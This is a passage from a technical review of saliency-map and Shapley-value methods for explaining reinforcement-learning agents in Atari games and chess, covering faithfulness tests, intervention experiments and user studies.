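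This is good evidence that SARFA finds the pieces a strong player would point to. It is weaker evidence about how the engine chose its move, since the experts were explaining the correct move and not Stockfish's calculations. The comparison may also underrate object saliency because of how the scores were scaled, which is a separate issue from whether the method explains the choice of move. All scores were scaled to run from 0 to 1. Removing Black's trapped queen would presumably raise the value of White's move and give the queen a negative w. If the scaling kept the sign, the queen would rank near the bottom, even though it is the main target of the tactic.

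The Atari comparison has no such numbers. Puri and colleagues show example frames from Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, with SARFA's maps next to maps from the blur method. SARFA highlights fewer regions, which makes its maps neater but not necessarily right. The examples blur patches of the image rather than altering whole objects, so they do not test object-level explanation. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, which includes SARFA in its tests, notes that it works with any way of altering the input, so Puri and colleagues could have tested it on objects. Computing an object saliency map already produces all the Q-values that SARFA needs.

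### Objects that only matter together

One of the chess examples is a queen sacrifice on h7. Black's king has to capture the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a white bishop guards the king's escape square, g6. SARFA highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. Removing one piece at a time works here because the mate needs both the rook and the bishop. If a knight had also guarded g6, removing either the knight or the bishop would have left the mate in place, and both might have looked irrelevant. Puri and colleagues list among their method's limitations that it scores each piece independently and ignores how pieces depend on each other.

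The two ghosts that block one corridor in Ms. Pac-Man are the same kind of case, and two power pellets give a numerical example. Suppose both are within reach and either one is enough to escape the ghosts, which is worth 5 points. The Q-value is 10 with one or both pellets on the screen and 5 with neither. Erasing either pellet alone changes nothing, so each gets a w of 0, although together they account for half of the Q-value. The opposite error is also possible. If a key and a door are worth 5 together and nothing apart, erasing either one lowers the Q-value by 5, so the two w values add up to 10, twice the actual gain.

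Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players, handle both cases. An object's Shapley value is the change it makes when the objects are placed on an empty screen one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. The first pellet placed adds 5 and the second adds 0. Each pellet comes first in half the orders, so each gets 2.5. The key and the door also get 2.5 each, because whichever is placed second adds the 5.

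In general, let F be the set of all objects, and let v(C) be the Q-value when only the objects in C are on the screen. The Shapley value of object i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of objects that does not include i, and |C| is the number of objects in C. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the objects in C arrive before i. Object saliency keeps only one term of this sum, the one in which the object arrives last, and gives it all the weight.

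Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority. Any two parties can pass it, so all three get a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes. Scoring the parties by erasing one at a time would give each of them 0, because the other two could still pass the vote.

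Shapley values are the only way to share out the total that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the full screen and the empty one.
- Symmetry: two objects that always make the same difference get the same share.
- Nullity: an object that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of two quantities are the weighted sum of the shares for each.

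Nullity does not follow from efficiency, symmetry and linearity, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Splitting the total equally among all objects satisfies those three, but it would give a useless cherry as much credit as each pellet. Linearity helps explain the choice between actions, because the Shapley values for Q(s,right) − Q(s,left) are the values for going right minus the values for going left.

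This method has to run the network once for every set of objects, and k objects form 2ᵏ sets. At the 1.6 milliseconds per altered frame that the Atari benchmark needed, a map would take nearly half an hour for 20 objects and almost three weeks for 30. A full maze in Ms. Pac-Man has over a hundred dots, which makes running every set infeasible. Researchers usually average over a random sample of orders instead. They can also treat several inputs as one player, as Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) suggest for images in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. Pixels group naturally into objects, and dots could group naturally into rows. A faster check is to erase objects in pairs, which takes 11,175 extra runs for 150 objects, or under 20 seconds. This would show that the two power pellets can stand in for each other, but it would miss three objects that all stand in for one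 another.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) applies the approach described above for pellets to chess pieces. It removes pieces and uses SHAP, a method for approximating Shapley values, to divide the engine's evaluation of the position among them. Unlike Puri and colleagues' method, this accounts for how pieces work together. But the resulting shares explain the position's value to a player, not the choice of a move.

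### The action, the estimate and the outcome

Shapley values can divide up any number. In their 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues distinguish three targets for a reinforcement learning agent: the probability that it takes an action (behaviour), an estimate of its future reward (prediction), and the reward it actually gets (outcome).

They use a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and at the second it points left and gives 2 miles. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the car collects 8 points from the first junction and 9 from the second. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. The direction and the distance on the sign get the same credit in every case:

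| Junction | Behaviour (turn taken) | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.25 each | −0.25 each | 0 each |
| second | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 2.5 each |

Without the sign, the car turns the correct way half the time. Either piece of information is enough to make the correct turn certain, so the two share a gain of 0.5. Without a sign, the best prediction is the average of 8 and 9, and the sign at the first junction lowers it by 0.5. That sign doesn't affect the outcome, though, because the car would do equally well if it turned the other way. At the second junction, the car earns an average of 4 points by guessing and 9 by reading either part of the sign. Either part is therefore enough for the full gain of 5, as with the two pellets.

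Object saliency explains a prediction, since w is a change in the network's estimate. SARFA comes closer to explaining behaviour, although an agent that always takes the highest Q-value does not choose actions with softmax probabilities. Neither explains outcomes, because that would require an experiment: hide the ghost from the agent at the junction, let the agent choose a direction, then continue the game with the ghost still in it and count the points.

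Mixing up these targets can lead to quite wrong conclusions. An agent that plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. The predicted result is therefore the same from every board it meets, so no square gets credit for the prediction, even when two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block. The explanation of the outcome gives those two marks the most credit. In one of the small grid worlds in the 2023 paper, the agent's x coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than its y coordinate does. But knowing x alone also makes the worst move more likely, and the two coordinates contribute equally to performance.

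These methods differ from object saliency in how they remove information. Object saliency erases a ghost and shows the network a maze without it. Beechey and colleagues instead treat the missing information as unknown, and average the agent's behaviour over the situations it encounters that fit what is still known. They object that a made-up input may not correspond to any real state, which would make the agent's response hard to interpret. This is a fair criticism of Atari frames with objects painted over.

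But averaging over real situations also has a serious drawback. If the car uses only the direction on the sign and ignores the distance, the method still gives them equal credit, because they always go together at the two junctions the car visits. The method therefore cannot distinguish this car from one that uses both. Erasing the distance from the sign would show the difference, so the artificial image may be worth using to find out which cue an agent relies on.

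The mathematical guarantee behind Shapley values does not cover the explanations people give for them. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained at some length why the y coordinate mattered more than x in the Taxi game. Two years later, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. Their explanation had sounded plausible because it followed only a few terms of the Shapley sum.

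### Making it affordable, and putting the two repairs together

The largest exact calculation in the 2025 framework paper is for Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board, which has about 175,000 states. There the method gives the most credit to the one uncovered square that determines where the second mine is. For larger problems, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains a neural network to output the Shapley values directly. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek could compute the true values, and the network's mean squared error fell below 0.01.

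They then trained it on versions with up to 36 inputs, which have about 69 billion subsets. Training settled after roughly the same number of updates as with 24 inputs. Nobody can compute the true values at that size, so this shows that the training is stable but not that the explanations are accurate. A screen with 36 objects would have a similar number of inputs, but Mastermind has no pixels, touching sprites or missed detections.

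Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, use Shapley values to divide up the difference in value between the best action and another action. In a 3 × 3 grid where moving right is always best, the agent's two coordinates get 3.2 and 7.8 for moving right from the first square, and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next-best move. Subtracting leaves 0 and 2. The 3.2 that both moves share cancels out, just as the ghost did, and the whole advantage of moving right goes to the coordinate that changes when the agent moves right, as a person would expect.

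Shi and colleagues train a separate policy for every subset of coordinates, so the values come partly from other agents that learned to manage without the missing information. This limits what the values can show about a particular agent. Beechey and colleagues warn that a policy trained this way may have little to do with how the original agent would act. With objects, one can avoid retraining by erasing sets of them from the screen, reading the Q-values of both actions from the same network, and computing the Shapley values of the gap between the two. For the junction with one pellet and one ghost, this takes four screens.

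## Do the maps describe the agent's decisions correctly?

By construction, an object saliency map accurately shows how much the network's output changes when an object disappears from the picture. The tests so far give much weaker support to the explanations that people build on the maps. If the ghost has a w of −4, the Q-value rose by 4 without it. But readers usually also want to conclude that the agent recognises ghosts, that it would play differently if the ghost were gone, or that it keeps its distance from ghosts. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the agent's output, and these conclusions can be wrong even when every w is right.

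### Deleting what the map marks as important

Sundar compared object saliency with four other kinds of map using a score called AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), which earlier researchers had devised for image classifiers. The test deletes the most important parts of a frame first and records how quickly the agent loses confidence in its move. A program ranks the pixels by their importance on the map, overwrites the 9 × 9 patch around the top pixel, then the patch around the next one, and so on. After k patches the frame is xₖ, and f(xₖ) is the softmax share of the action that the agent chose on the intact frame x₀. The score after L patches is

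AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], with the sum over k from 0 to L

averaged over many frames. Suppose the share starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 as three patches disappear. The differences are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so the AOPC is 0.2. With a worse ranking of the patches, the share might go to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for an AOPC of 0.075.

Sundar took frames from one episode of Ms. Pac-Man played by one trained DQN and plotted the results without printing the values. Object saliency scored highest. A method that searches for the smallest smooth mask that lowers the output most scored about as well over the first few patches. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, scored slightly higher than pixel saliency. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, scored lowest. All three gradient methods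 scored below zero at some point, which under the formula above means that deleting the patches they ranked highest made the agent favour its chosen action more strongly.

We would also expect this ranking if the test favoured maps made by deletion, because the top two methods alter the image and the bottom three use gradients. On an 84 × 84 input, a 9 × 9 patch is large enough to cover a ghost, so the test nearly repeats the operation that produced the object map. The map and the test could still have disagreed, because object saliency erases one object at a time and measures the Q-value, while AOPC deletes patches cumulatively and measures the softmax share. But most of the screen is maze, so any map that ranks sprites above walls should do well. Deleting the objects in random order would have shown whether the w values add anything to knowing where the objects are.

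*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* uses insertion instead of deletion because the researchers thought deletion was too similar to the way perturbation maps are made. The test starts with a hidden screen, either black or random noise, and uncovers 84 pixels at a time in the map's order of importance. If the map is good, the agent's output should rise early, so the score is the area under the output curve. The researchers ran the test on 1,000 states from each of four games, with one DQN agent per game. They measured the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the full screen, and an estimate of the action's advantage, calculated as its Q-value minus the unweighted average over all actions.

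The benchmark did not include object saliency. The most similar methods it included are Occlusion Sensitivity with small black patches, which uses the same subtraction as object saliency, and LIME, which erases whole image segments in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. The table gives mean scores for the black screen. SLIC is one of the three segmentation algorithms the researchers tried with LIME, and SARFA is the score from the previous section that compares an action with its alternatives.

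| Game | Output | Random map | Occlusion | SARFA | LIME (SLIC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-value | 0.53 | 3.08 | 0.83 | 2.47 |
| | advantage | 0.06 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.67 |
| Frostbite | Q-value | 0.51 | 5.65 | 1.53 | 3.25 |
| | advantage | 0.16 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Space Invaders | Q-value | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| | advantage | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Breakout | Q-value | 2.13 | 3.16 | 1.97 | 6.12 |
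| | advantage | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Occlusion does much better than SARFA on the Q-value, and SARFA does better on the advantage in every game. This supports the earlier argument that a plain difference in Q-values describes how the agent rates its situation more than why it prefers one move. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, but none of the SARFA maps that the researchers looked at did. The score gives some indication of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

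Segments helped most in Breakout, where LIME with SLIC came first or second on every measure. This is mildly encouraging for object saliency, which also erases whole regions, but in the other games segments had no consistent advantage over small patches. Scores also varied widely between frames. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion averaged 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2, so a method with a better average can easily do worse on the frame someone wants to explain.

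Insertion is also partly circular, because its scores depend on the fill colour. When the screen was hidden with noise, the Ms. Pac-Man maps made with black patches scored 0.54 on the Q-value, below the 0.85 of a random map. Maps made with grey patches scored 2.98 on noise and 0.32 on black. The researchers had also chosen every method's settings by how well they did on insertion. They concluded that no method finds the most relevant region in general, and that each measures something narrower, which depends on how it erases parts of the screen and which output it uses. Object saliency roughly measures which objects' presence affects the agent's estimate of a move, given a particular way of painting them out.

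### Changing or fooling the network

A faithful map should change when the network's weights change. The benchmark tests this by replacing the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output layer, and comparing the new map with the original after each step. If the two still look alike, the map cannot depend much on what the network learned.

Most methods passed, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues barely changed when the researchers randomised the output layer. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. The maps became far more sensitive to the weights when the researchers measured only the change for the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes over all actions. Object saliency already uses the chosen action alone, so it would probably pass this part of the test too.

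LIME's result is more worrying for object maps. Its maps stayed very similar even for random networks, on a similarity measure that picks up edges. This is probably because LIME uses the same segments for a given frame every time, so their outlines appear on every map. Object maps have the same property. With random weights, the map would still clearly show ghosts and pellets in the right places, and only the shades would differ. A viewer who judges the map by whether it looks sensible is therefore partly judging the object detector. The benchmark also counts a map and its negative as similar, so it does not test valence and would not detect an object map that showed every good object as bad.

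Sundar used a different kind of interference, adversarial noise, which changes an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network picks another action. In the game Freeway, it switched the agent's choice from up to down. The noisy frame is

x* = x + ε sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is a loss that grows as the network moves away from its original choice, and ε limits the size of the change. As ε shrank, the visible noise remained only on objects, and Sundar took this as evidence that objects matter most to the network. The formula doesn't explain the pattern, though. It changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount ε, so a smaller ε should fade the noise everywhere equally. Sundar also mentions limits based on other norms, and under some of these the noise is proportional to the gradient, so weak background noise would drop out of sight first. In that case the pictures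 show where the gradient is largest, which is what a pixel saliency map shows.

The noise also gives a check on the maps, because a map should change if the agent's choice does. Sundar shows one frame from Freeway and one from Space Invaders, in which noise changes the object maps obviously but changes the pixel maps in ways that are hard to interpret. Sundar suggests that a person or a simple classifier could learn to spot the noise from object maps. No one measured how often this would work, or how often an ordinary frame would be mistaken for a noisy one. Part of the difference between the object maps might also come from the segmentation, which may draw different regions on a noisy frame.

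Sundar's comparison of two trained agents is a weaker test. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN, scored almost twice as much on Ms. Pac-Man as the value prediction network (VPN) described earlier. On three frames for each agent, the Rainbow maps put the most weight on pellets close to the player and along its path, and all distant objects had about the same influence. In the VPN maps, distant objects also affected the decision. This distraction might explain VPN's lower score, but the agents also differ in architecture and training, and Sundar did not test whether distant pellets lowered VPN's score. One could remove them from the game and see whether VPN plays better.

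### Screens the game would never show

Both deletion and insertion give the network images unlike those it was trained on. An insertion test starts with a screen that is all black or noise, and some agents in the benchmark gave this empty screen a higher value than the real one. Erasing a single object is a much smaller change, but Atrey and colleagues raise the same objection to it. Training adjusts the network only on frames that the game produces, so its output for any other image may not be a sensible estimate. A large w could therefore mean that the ghost matters, or that the network responds oddly to a maze with a hole where the ghost was.

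This problem is more serious for some objects than for others. Dots in Ms. Pac-Man disappear throughout the game, so a screen with one dot removed looks almost ordinary, except that the score, if visible, is slightly too low. Missing bricks are just as normal in Breakout. But Breakout never shows a screen without a paddle, so the network has not been trained to estimate the value of such a screen. The w of a dot is therefore easier to trust than the w of the player's own figure.

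The network's reaction to a strange image is a real property of the network, but it may never affect play. Comparing several ways of replacing an object helps. If flat colour, inpainting and blur all give the object the same sign and roughly the same rank, it is less likely that the network is reacting to one particular replacement. But Atari games don't produce blurred ghosts either, so all three replacements could mislead in the same way.

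The most convincing reply is to change the game instead of editing the picture, so that the game draws the new screen. This can also create situations that never occur in ordinary play, but the sprites, walls and score are at least consistent with each other.

### Testing explanations by changing the game

Atrey and colleagues first reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps. Of 90 papers that cited the main methods, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only 3 claims had any further evidence. Some would be hard to test. For example, one claim was that an agent in the diving game Seaquest had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would prove that wrong.

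Five of the claims came from object-based maps, and two of these had been tested, a higher rate than for any other type. Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara, one of the inventors of object saliency, ran both tests. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it knew. The agent kept to its route and left the pellet. In Space Invaders they inverted a triangle of enemy ships, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. However, the survey's "object" category is broad, and the other three claims came from a network that learned to segment moving objects. None of the 11 papers was written only by the group that invented the erasing method.

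Atrey and colleagues suggest writing each claim in a form that an experiment could refute: certain concepts are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They sort the experiments into three kinds. A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game, as adversarial noise does. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept, for example by mirroring the whole screen. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes the concept as well, for example by teleporting the player to a new position. Erasing an object from the picture is usually a distortion, since the object is still in the game. But its effect can resemble a fat-hand intervention. In Frostbite, for example, erasing the ice makes the player seem to be standing in the sea.

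For their own experiments they used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers directly set the bricks, the score or the enemies' positions. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar, and measured an object's salience by averaging the saliency map over a box around it.

The Breakout experiment tested the popular claim that agents aim for tunnels. A player opens a tunnel by knocking out a column of bricks, and the ball can then bounce around behind the wall and score heavily. People inferred the claim from saliency maps, which often highlight the tunnel. If agents do aim for it, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, mirrored the bricks together with the ball and paddle, and shifted the wall sideways. The highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened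 when they moved right. The mirrored examples use blur maps, and there is no separate Breakout result for object saliency.

This is good evidence against the tunnel explanation, but it doesn't show that the maps were wrong. The agent may react to a gap on the right and ignore the same gap on the left. The map would then be faithful, and the general rule that people inferred from it would be wrong. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* similarly objects that when a hypothesis fails, the experiment doesn't show whether the map was faulty or people misread it.

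The first Amidar experiment does report object saliency separately. In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The experiment tested a possible reason why the displayed score was so salient. The game always runs the same way, so the agent may have used the score as a clock to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at the same intervals, fixing it for the whole game, and counting down from 3,000. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

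The agent earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, yet the score stayed about as salient as before. Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in object saliency. The correlations were 0.27 for the resets, 0.14 for random numbers, 0.04 for the fixed score and 0.12 for the countdown. They describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but their table shows that three of the four are significant. All four are still weak, and even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from the way they measured saliency, because they set it to zero once an agent had died, when its reward also stopped growing.

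The paper treats this as a failure of the maps, and it is one if a map is supposed to show what the agent does with the score. But the map was right to highlight the score display, since tampering with the score hurt the agent's performance. The map could not show how the agent used the score or which changes to it would do the most damage.

The second Amidar experiment tested whether the agent watches for nearby enemies, since enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and correlated each enemy's object saliency with its distance from the player. They then moved the enemies closer or further away. If the agent does watch for nearby enemies, the correlations should be clearly negative.

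| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 |

The value for enemy 2 in ordinary play is probably a misprint for about −0.030, which would match its p-value of 0.35. Only enemy 4 then shows a real tendency in the predicted direction, and this disappears when the researchers move the enemy themselves. Something else that tends to happen when enemy 4 is near must have made it salient. Blur maps seemed to support the prediction better in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies, but moving the enemies removed most of that too. Blurring an enemy right next to the player also blurs the player, which might explain why the blur maps showed stronger correlations in ordinary play and, if so, means that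 erasing one object at a time avoided a misleading result.

However, distance is a rough measure of danger. Atrey and colleagues added horizontal and vertical distance, so an enemy a few pixels away on another path counted as close even though it may have been harmless. The agents could also have memorised a safe route without watching the enemies. The experiment therefore refutes a natural reading of the maps, but it doesn't show that the maps misrepresented how the agent responded to each enemy. The conclusion that maps are exploratory tools and need experiments to back them up seems right, though it rests on two games and one type of agent.

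### Predicting which agents will fail

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that maps can do better when researchers ask a narrow question and test the answer. The researchers add up the saliency over each object's pixels and average over 50 inputs, rather than interpreting single frames. This gives each object's share of the agent's attention. They repeat this on the same inputs throughout training, so any change in the shares must come from the network's weights.

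Their main method is layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't erase objects. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. They applied it to agents trained with four algorithms (DQN, the related QR-DQN, and the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO) on four Atari games, with ten agents for each combination of algorithm and game.

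In Breakout, all the agents quickly moved their attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and paddle, before their results improved. The bricks' share of attention later climbed back to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed around 20% in the actor-critic agents, A2C and PPO. QR-DQN reached about the same game score as the actor-critic agents, so scores alone would not have revealed this difference. If the maps are correct, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents but not the actor-critic agents. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents were almost unaffected. Changing a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall harmed none of the agents.

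The store of past moves that DQN and QR-DQN learn from seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers enlarged it from 100 moves to a million, the bricks' share of attention rose from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with smaller stores also coped better with recoloured bricks, although the effect was less clear for QR-DQN. These figures come from three agents per setting.

A second test used a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, agents earned rewards only for scoring with the first ball, while in the other they also earned a point for hitting the second. The researchers gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes hit it,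 which a score table would not show.

The main patterns also appeared with gradient maps, smoothed gradients and blur maps, although the size of each object's share varied. The results therefore depend less on one method, but none of the four methods used is object saliency. In the custom Pong game, the other three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, which object saliency leaves out by design. Adding up saliency also favours large objects. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball, it got a much larger share even before the agent had learned anything. The shares are also not positive or negative, so researchers could use them to identify the bricks as important but not to tell whether more bricks made the agent's prospects look better or worse.

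The successful prediction concerns averages over many agents and frames, so it doesn't show that a map of any single move is correct. It also suggests a practical use for object maps. Researchers can find an object with an unexpectedly large share, change it in the game, and measure the effect on the agent's play.

### A games console with no secrets

None of these tests can compare the map with a known correct answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* describes two software reconstructions of the Atari 2600 console, written in different programming languages. On all 64 games tested, both versions matched a reference emulator in every byte of the console's 128-byte memory and every pixel on the screen. The researchers also made the console differentiable, so that a gradient can run from a pixel back to the memory, the game program or the joystick.

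This makes the workings of the game machine known. Researchers can work out which stored values and instructions produced any pixel, so they can check whether an attribution method is right. In Space Invaders, moving the joystick right moves the player's cannon. A plain gradient from the screen to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny change to the joystick doesn't shift it. The map would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect on the screen. With a smoothed version of the position, the whole gradient for "right" correctly falls on the cannon.

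Knowing how the console draws a ghost doesn't explain why a trained DQN runs from it, and the researchers say that they studied no learned agent and ranked no explanation methods. Object saliency cannot run directly on the console, because it erases objects from a network's input picture, and the picture is the console's output. The console could still help with the problem of unnatural inputs. Someone could change the memory that controls a ghost and let the original game program draw the result. This would require only an exact emulator, not gradients.

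To check whether a saliency map describes an agent's decisions correctly, researchers need an agent whose reasons they already know. One way to get one is to add a feature to the screen for the agent to rely on. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* notes that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps only in an experiment where they had added such a feature.

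## Do object saliency maps help people understand and predict an agent?

The evidence that object saliency maps help people understand and predict an agent is weak. People can match a map to the piece of play it belongs to somewhat better than chance. But when Iyer and colleagues compared the maps with plain screenshots, people predicted the agent's next move about equally well with either. In a later chess study, object saliency maps made players much worse at finding the right move.

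Studies often mix three outcomes: whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the agent's next action, and whether it helps them notice that an agent is faulty. An explanation can easily do well on one and badly on another. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) asked participants only for a yes or no on whether a saliency map was reasonable and fitted their own understanding. A correct map of an agent that had learned the wrong thing would probably get a no. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) is more careful, and its trial with 70 people has separate hypotheses for finding the cause of an agent's failure, satisfaction, trust and mental effort. Many studies don't test explanations on people at all. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74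 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

### Matching maps to play

Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 people at the University of Pittsburgh. Lewis, Li and Sycara (2020) report in *Deep Learning, Transparency and Trust in Human Robot Teamwork* that the participants were in their twenties and came from a human factors class. They watched clips of an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man on a projector and wrote their answers on paper. The agent received object channels as well as the screen image.

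In the first task, participants matched object saliency maps to clips of the agent playing. In each of 20 trials, they watched a five-second clip twice, ending just after the agent made an important move. They then saw three frames of saliency maps and judged whether these came from the clip. Half the time they did, and otherwise they came from a clip in which Ms. Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently, so participants could not answer from her position alone.

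Participants were right 61.0% of the time (standard deviation 14.0 points), compared with 50% for guessing, so the maps carried some information. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, which suggests that people need practice with the maps.

Two of the printed p-values do not match their t statistics. For the improvement with practice, the paper reports t(39) = 3.10 and p = 0.04, but that t value gives a p of about 0.004, so a zero is probably missing. For the finding that people answered "match" more often when the maps matched, it reports t(18) = 2.91 and p < 0.001, but the correct p is about 0.009. Both effects are still significant with the corrected values, so the conclusions do not change.

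The paper also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, which it calls good classification, but this figure describes the group. The researchers scored each clip by the percentage of the 40 participants who answered "match". An area of 0.81 means that a matching clip got a higher score than a non-matching one in about 81% of pairs. Pooling votes cancels out many individual mistakes. For one person who gives a single yes or no per clip, with equal numbers of matching and non-matching clips, the area equals the accuracy, so the average area for an individual was 0.61.

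A pooled area of 0.81 is rather low for 40 votes. If each person independently had a 61% chance of being right on each clip, the pooled area would be about 0.98. The gap suggests that some clips misled most of the class in the same way.

Participants could also do the matching task without understanding the agent. An object map shows where the ghosts and the remaining dots are, so a participant could compare those positions with the clip and ignore the shading. Including some maps from an untrained network would have shown whether people were using the agent's reactions or just the layout.

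### Predicting the next move

For the prediction task, the researchers split the participants into two groups of 20. Everyone watched ten new clips that stopped just before an important move. After each clip, one group saw three screenshots from the end of it, and the other saw object saliency maps of the same three frames. Participants predicted the direction of the move, circled the objects they thought had influenced it, and explained their answer.

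The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference. The standard deviations were 12.8 and 10.4 points, so the margin of error on the difference is between seven and eight points. The experiment therefore rules out a large average benefit on these clips but not a modest one. Lewis and colleagues later wrote that predictions from the maps were not significantly better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the reported numbers, because 58.0% would be significantly above chance for a group this size even if every junction had only two exits.

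Results differed greatly between clips, which the average doesn't show. The map group did better on trials 3 and 9, and the screenshot group did better on trial 2. None of these three differences would pass a standard correction for ten comparisons, so any one of them could be due to chance. But a test across all the trials found that the effect of the maps varied from clip to clip (p = 0.005).

In trial 9, Ms. Pac-Man is heading down and can either continue towards some pellets or turn left towards a cherry. In the screenshot group, 75% predicted that she would turn left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. In the map group, 60% correctly predicted that she would continue down, and they pointed to the dark objects below her. Iyer and colleagues take this as a case where people wrongly assume that the agent wants what a human player would want, and the map corrects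 this assumption.

That may be right, but the map also made the cherry much less tempting. It showed shaded shapes without walls or clear identities, so the map group may have done better because nothing they saw looked like a cherry. A third group with the screenshot and the map side by side would have helped to separate the two explanations, and would have been closer to how people would use a map in practice.

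The maps had another possible advantage, because an object saliency map is normally computed for the action the agent rates highest. A map of the frame at the junction therefore already depends on the move that participants have to predict. Even so, the map group did no better overall. The researchers attribute this to the short training, with only two practice trials, and to the group setting. Both could well have mattered, given how much people improved during the matching task.

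### Turning maps into sentences

A reader of an object map still has to work out what the shades mean for the move. Sundar wrote a program that does this with fixed rules:

1. Find the objects within 70 pixels of Ms. Pac-Man and sort them into eight directions.
2. Add up the saliency in each direction, and pick the direction that most supports the move and the one that most opposes it.
3. In each of these two directions, pick the object with the strongest effect.
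4. Measure the shortest path through the maze to that object before and after the move, to see whether Ms. Pac-Man is getting closer.
5. Put the results into a sentence template.

For one frame, the program wrote, "Pacman's current action 'Downright' is strongly supported by object 'Pellet' in 'RIGHT' direction." In its last line for the same frame, it wrote that a pellet in the down direction attracted Pacman. The two lines differ because the first uses the change in saliency from one frame to the next and the second uses the current map, but an untrained reader could not know that.

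Adding up saliency by direction can also hide the reason for a move. In the earlier junction example, a pellet with a w of 3 and a ghost with a w of −4 were in the same corridor. They sum to −1, so the program would count that direction as opposing the move. It would then mention the ghost and could leave out the pellet, which was the reason Ms. Pac-Man went that way.

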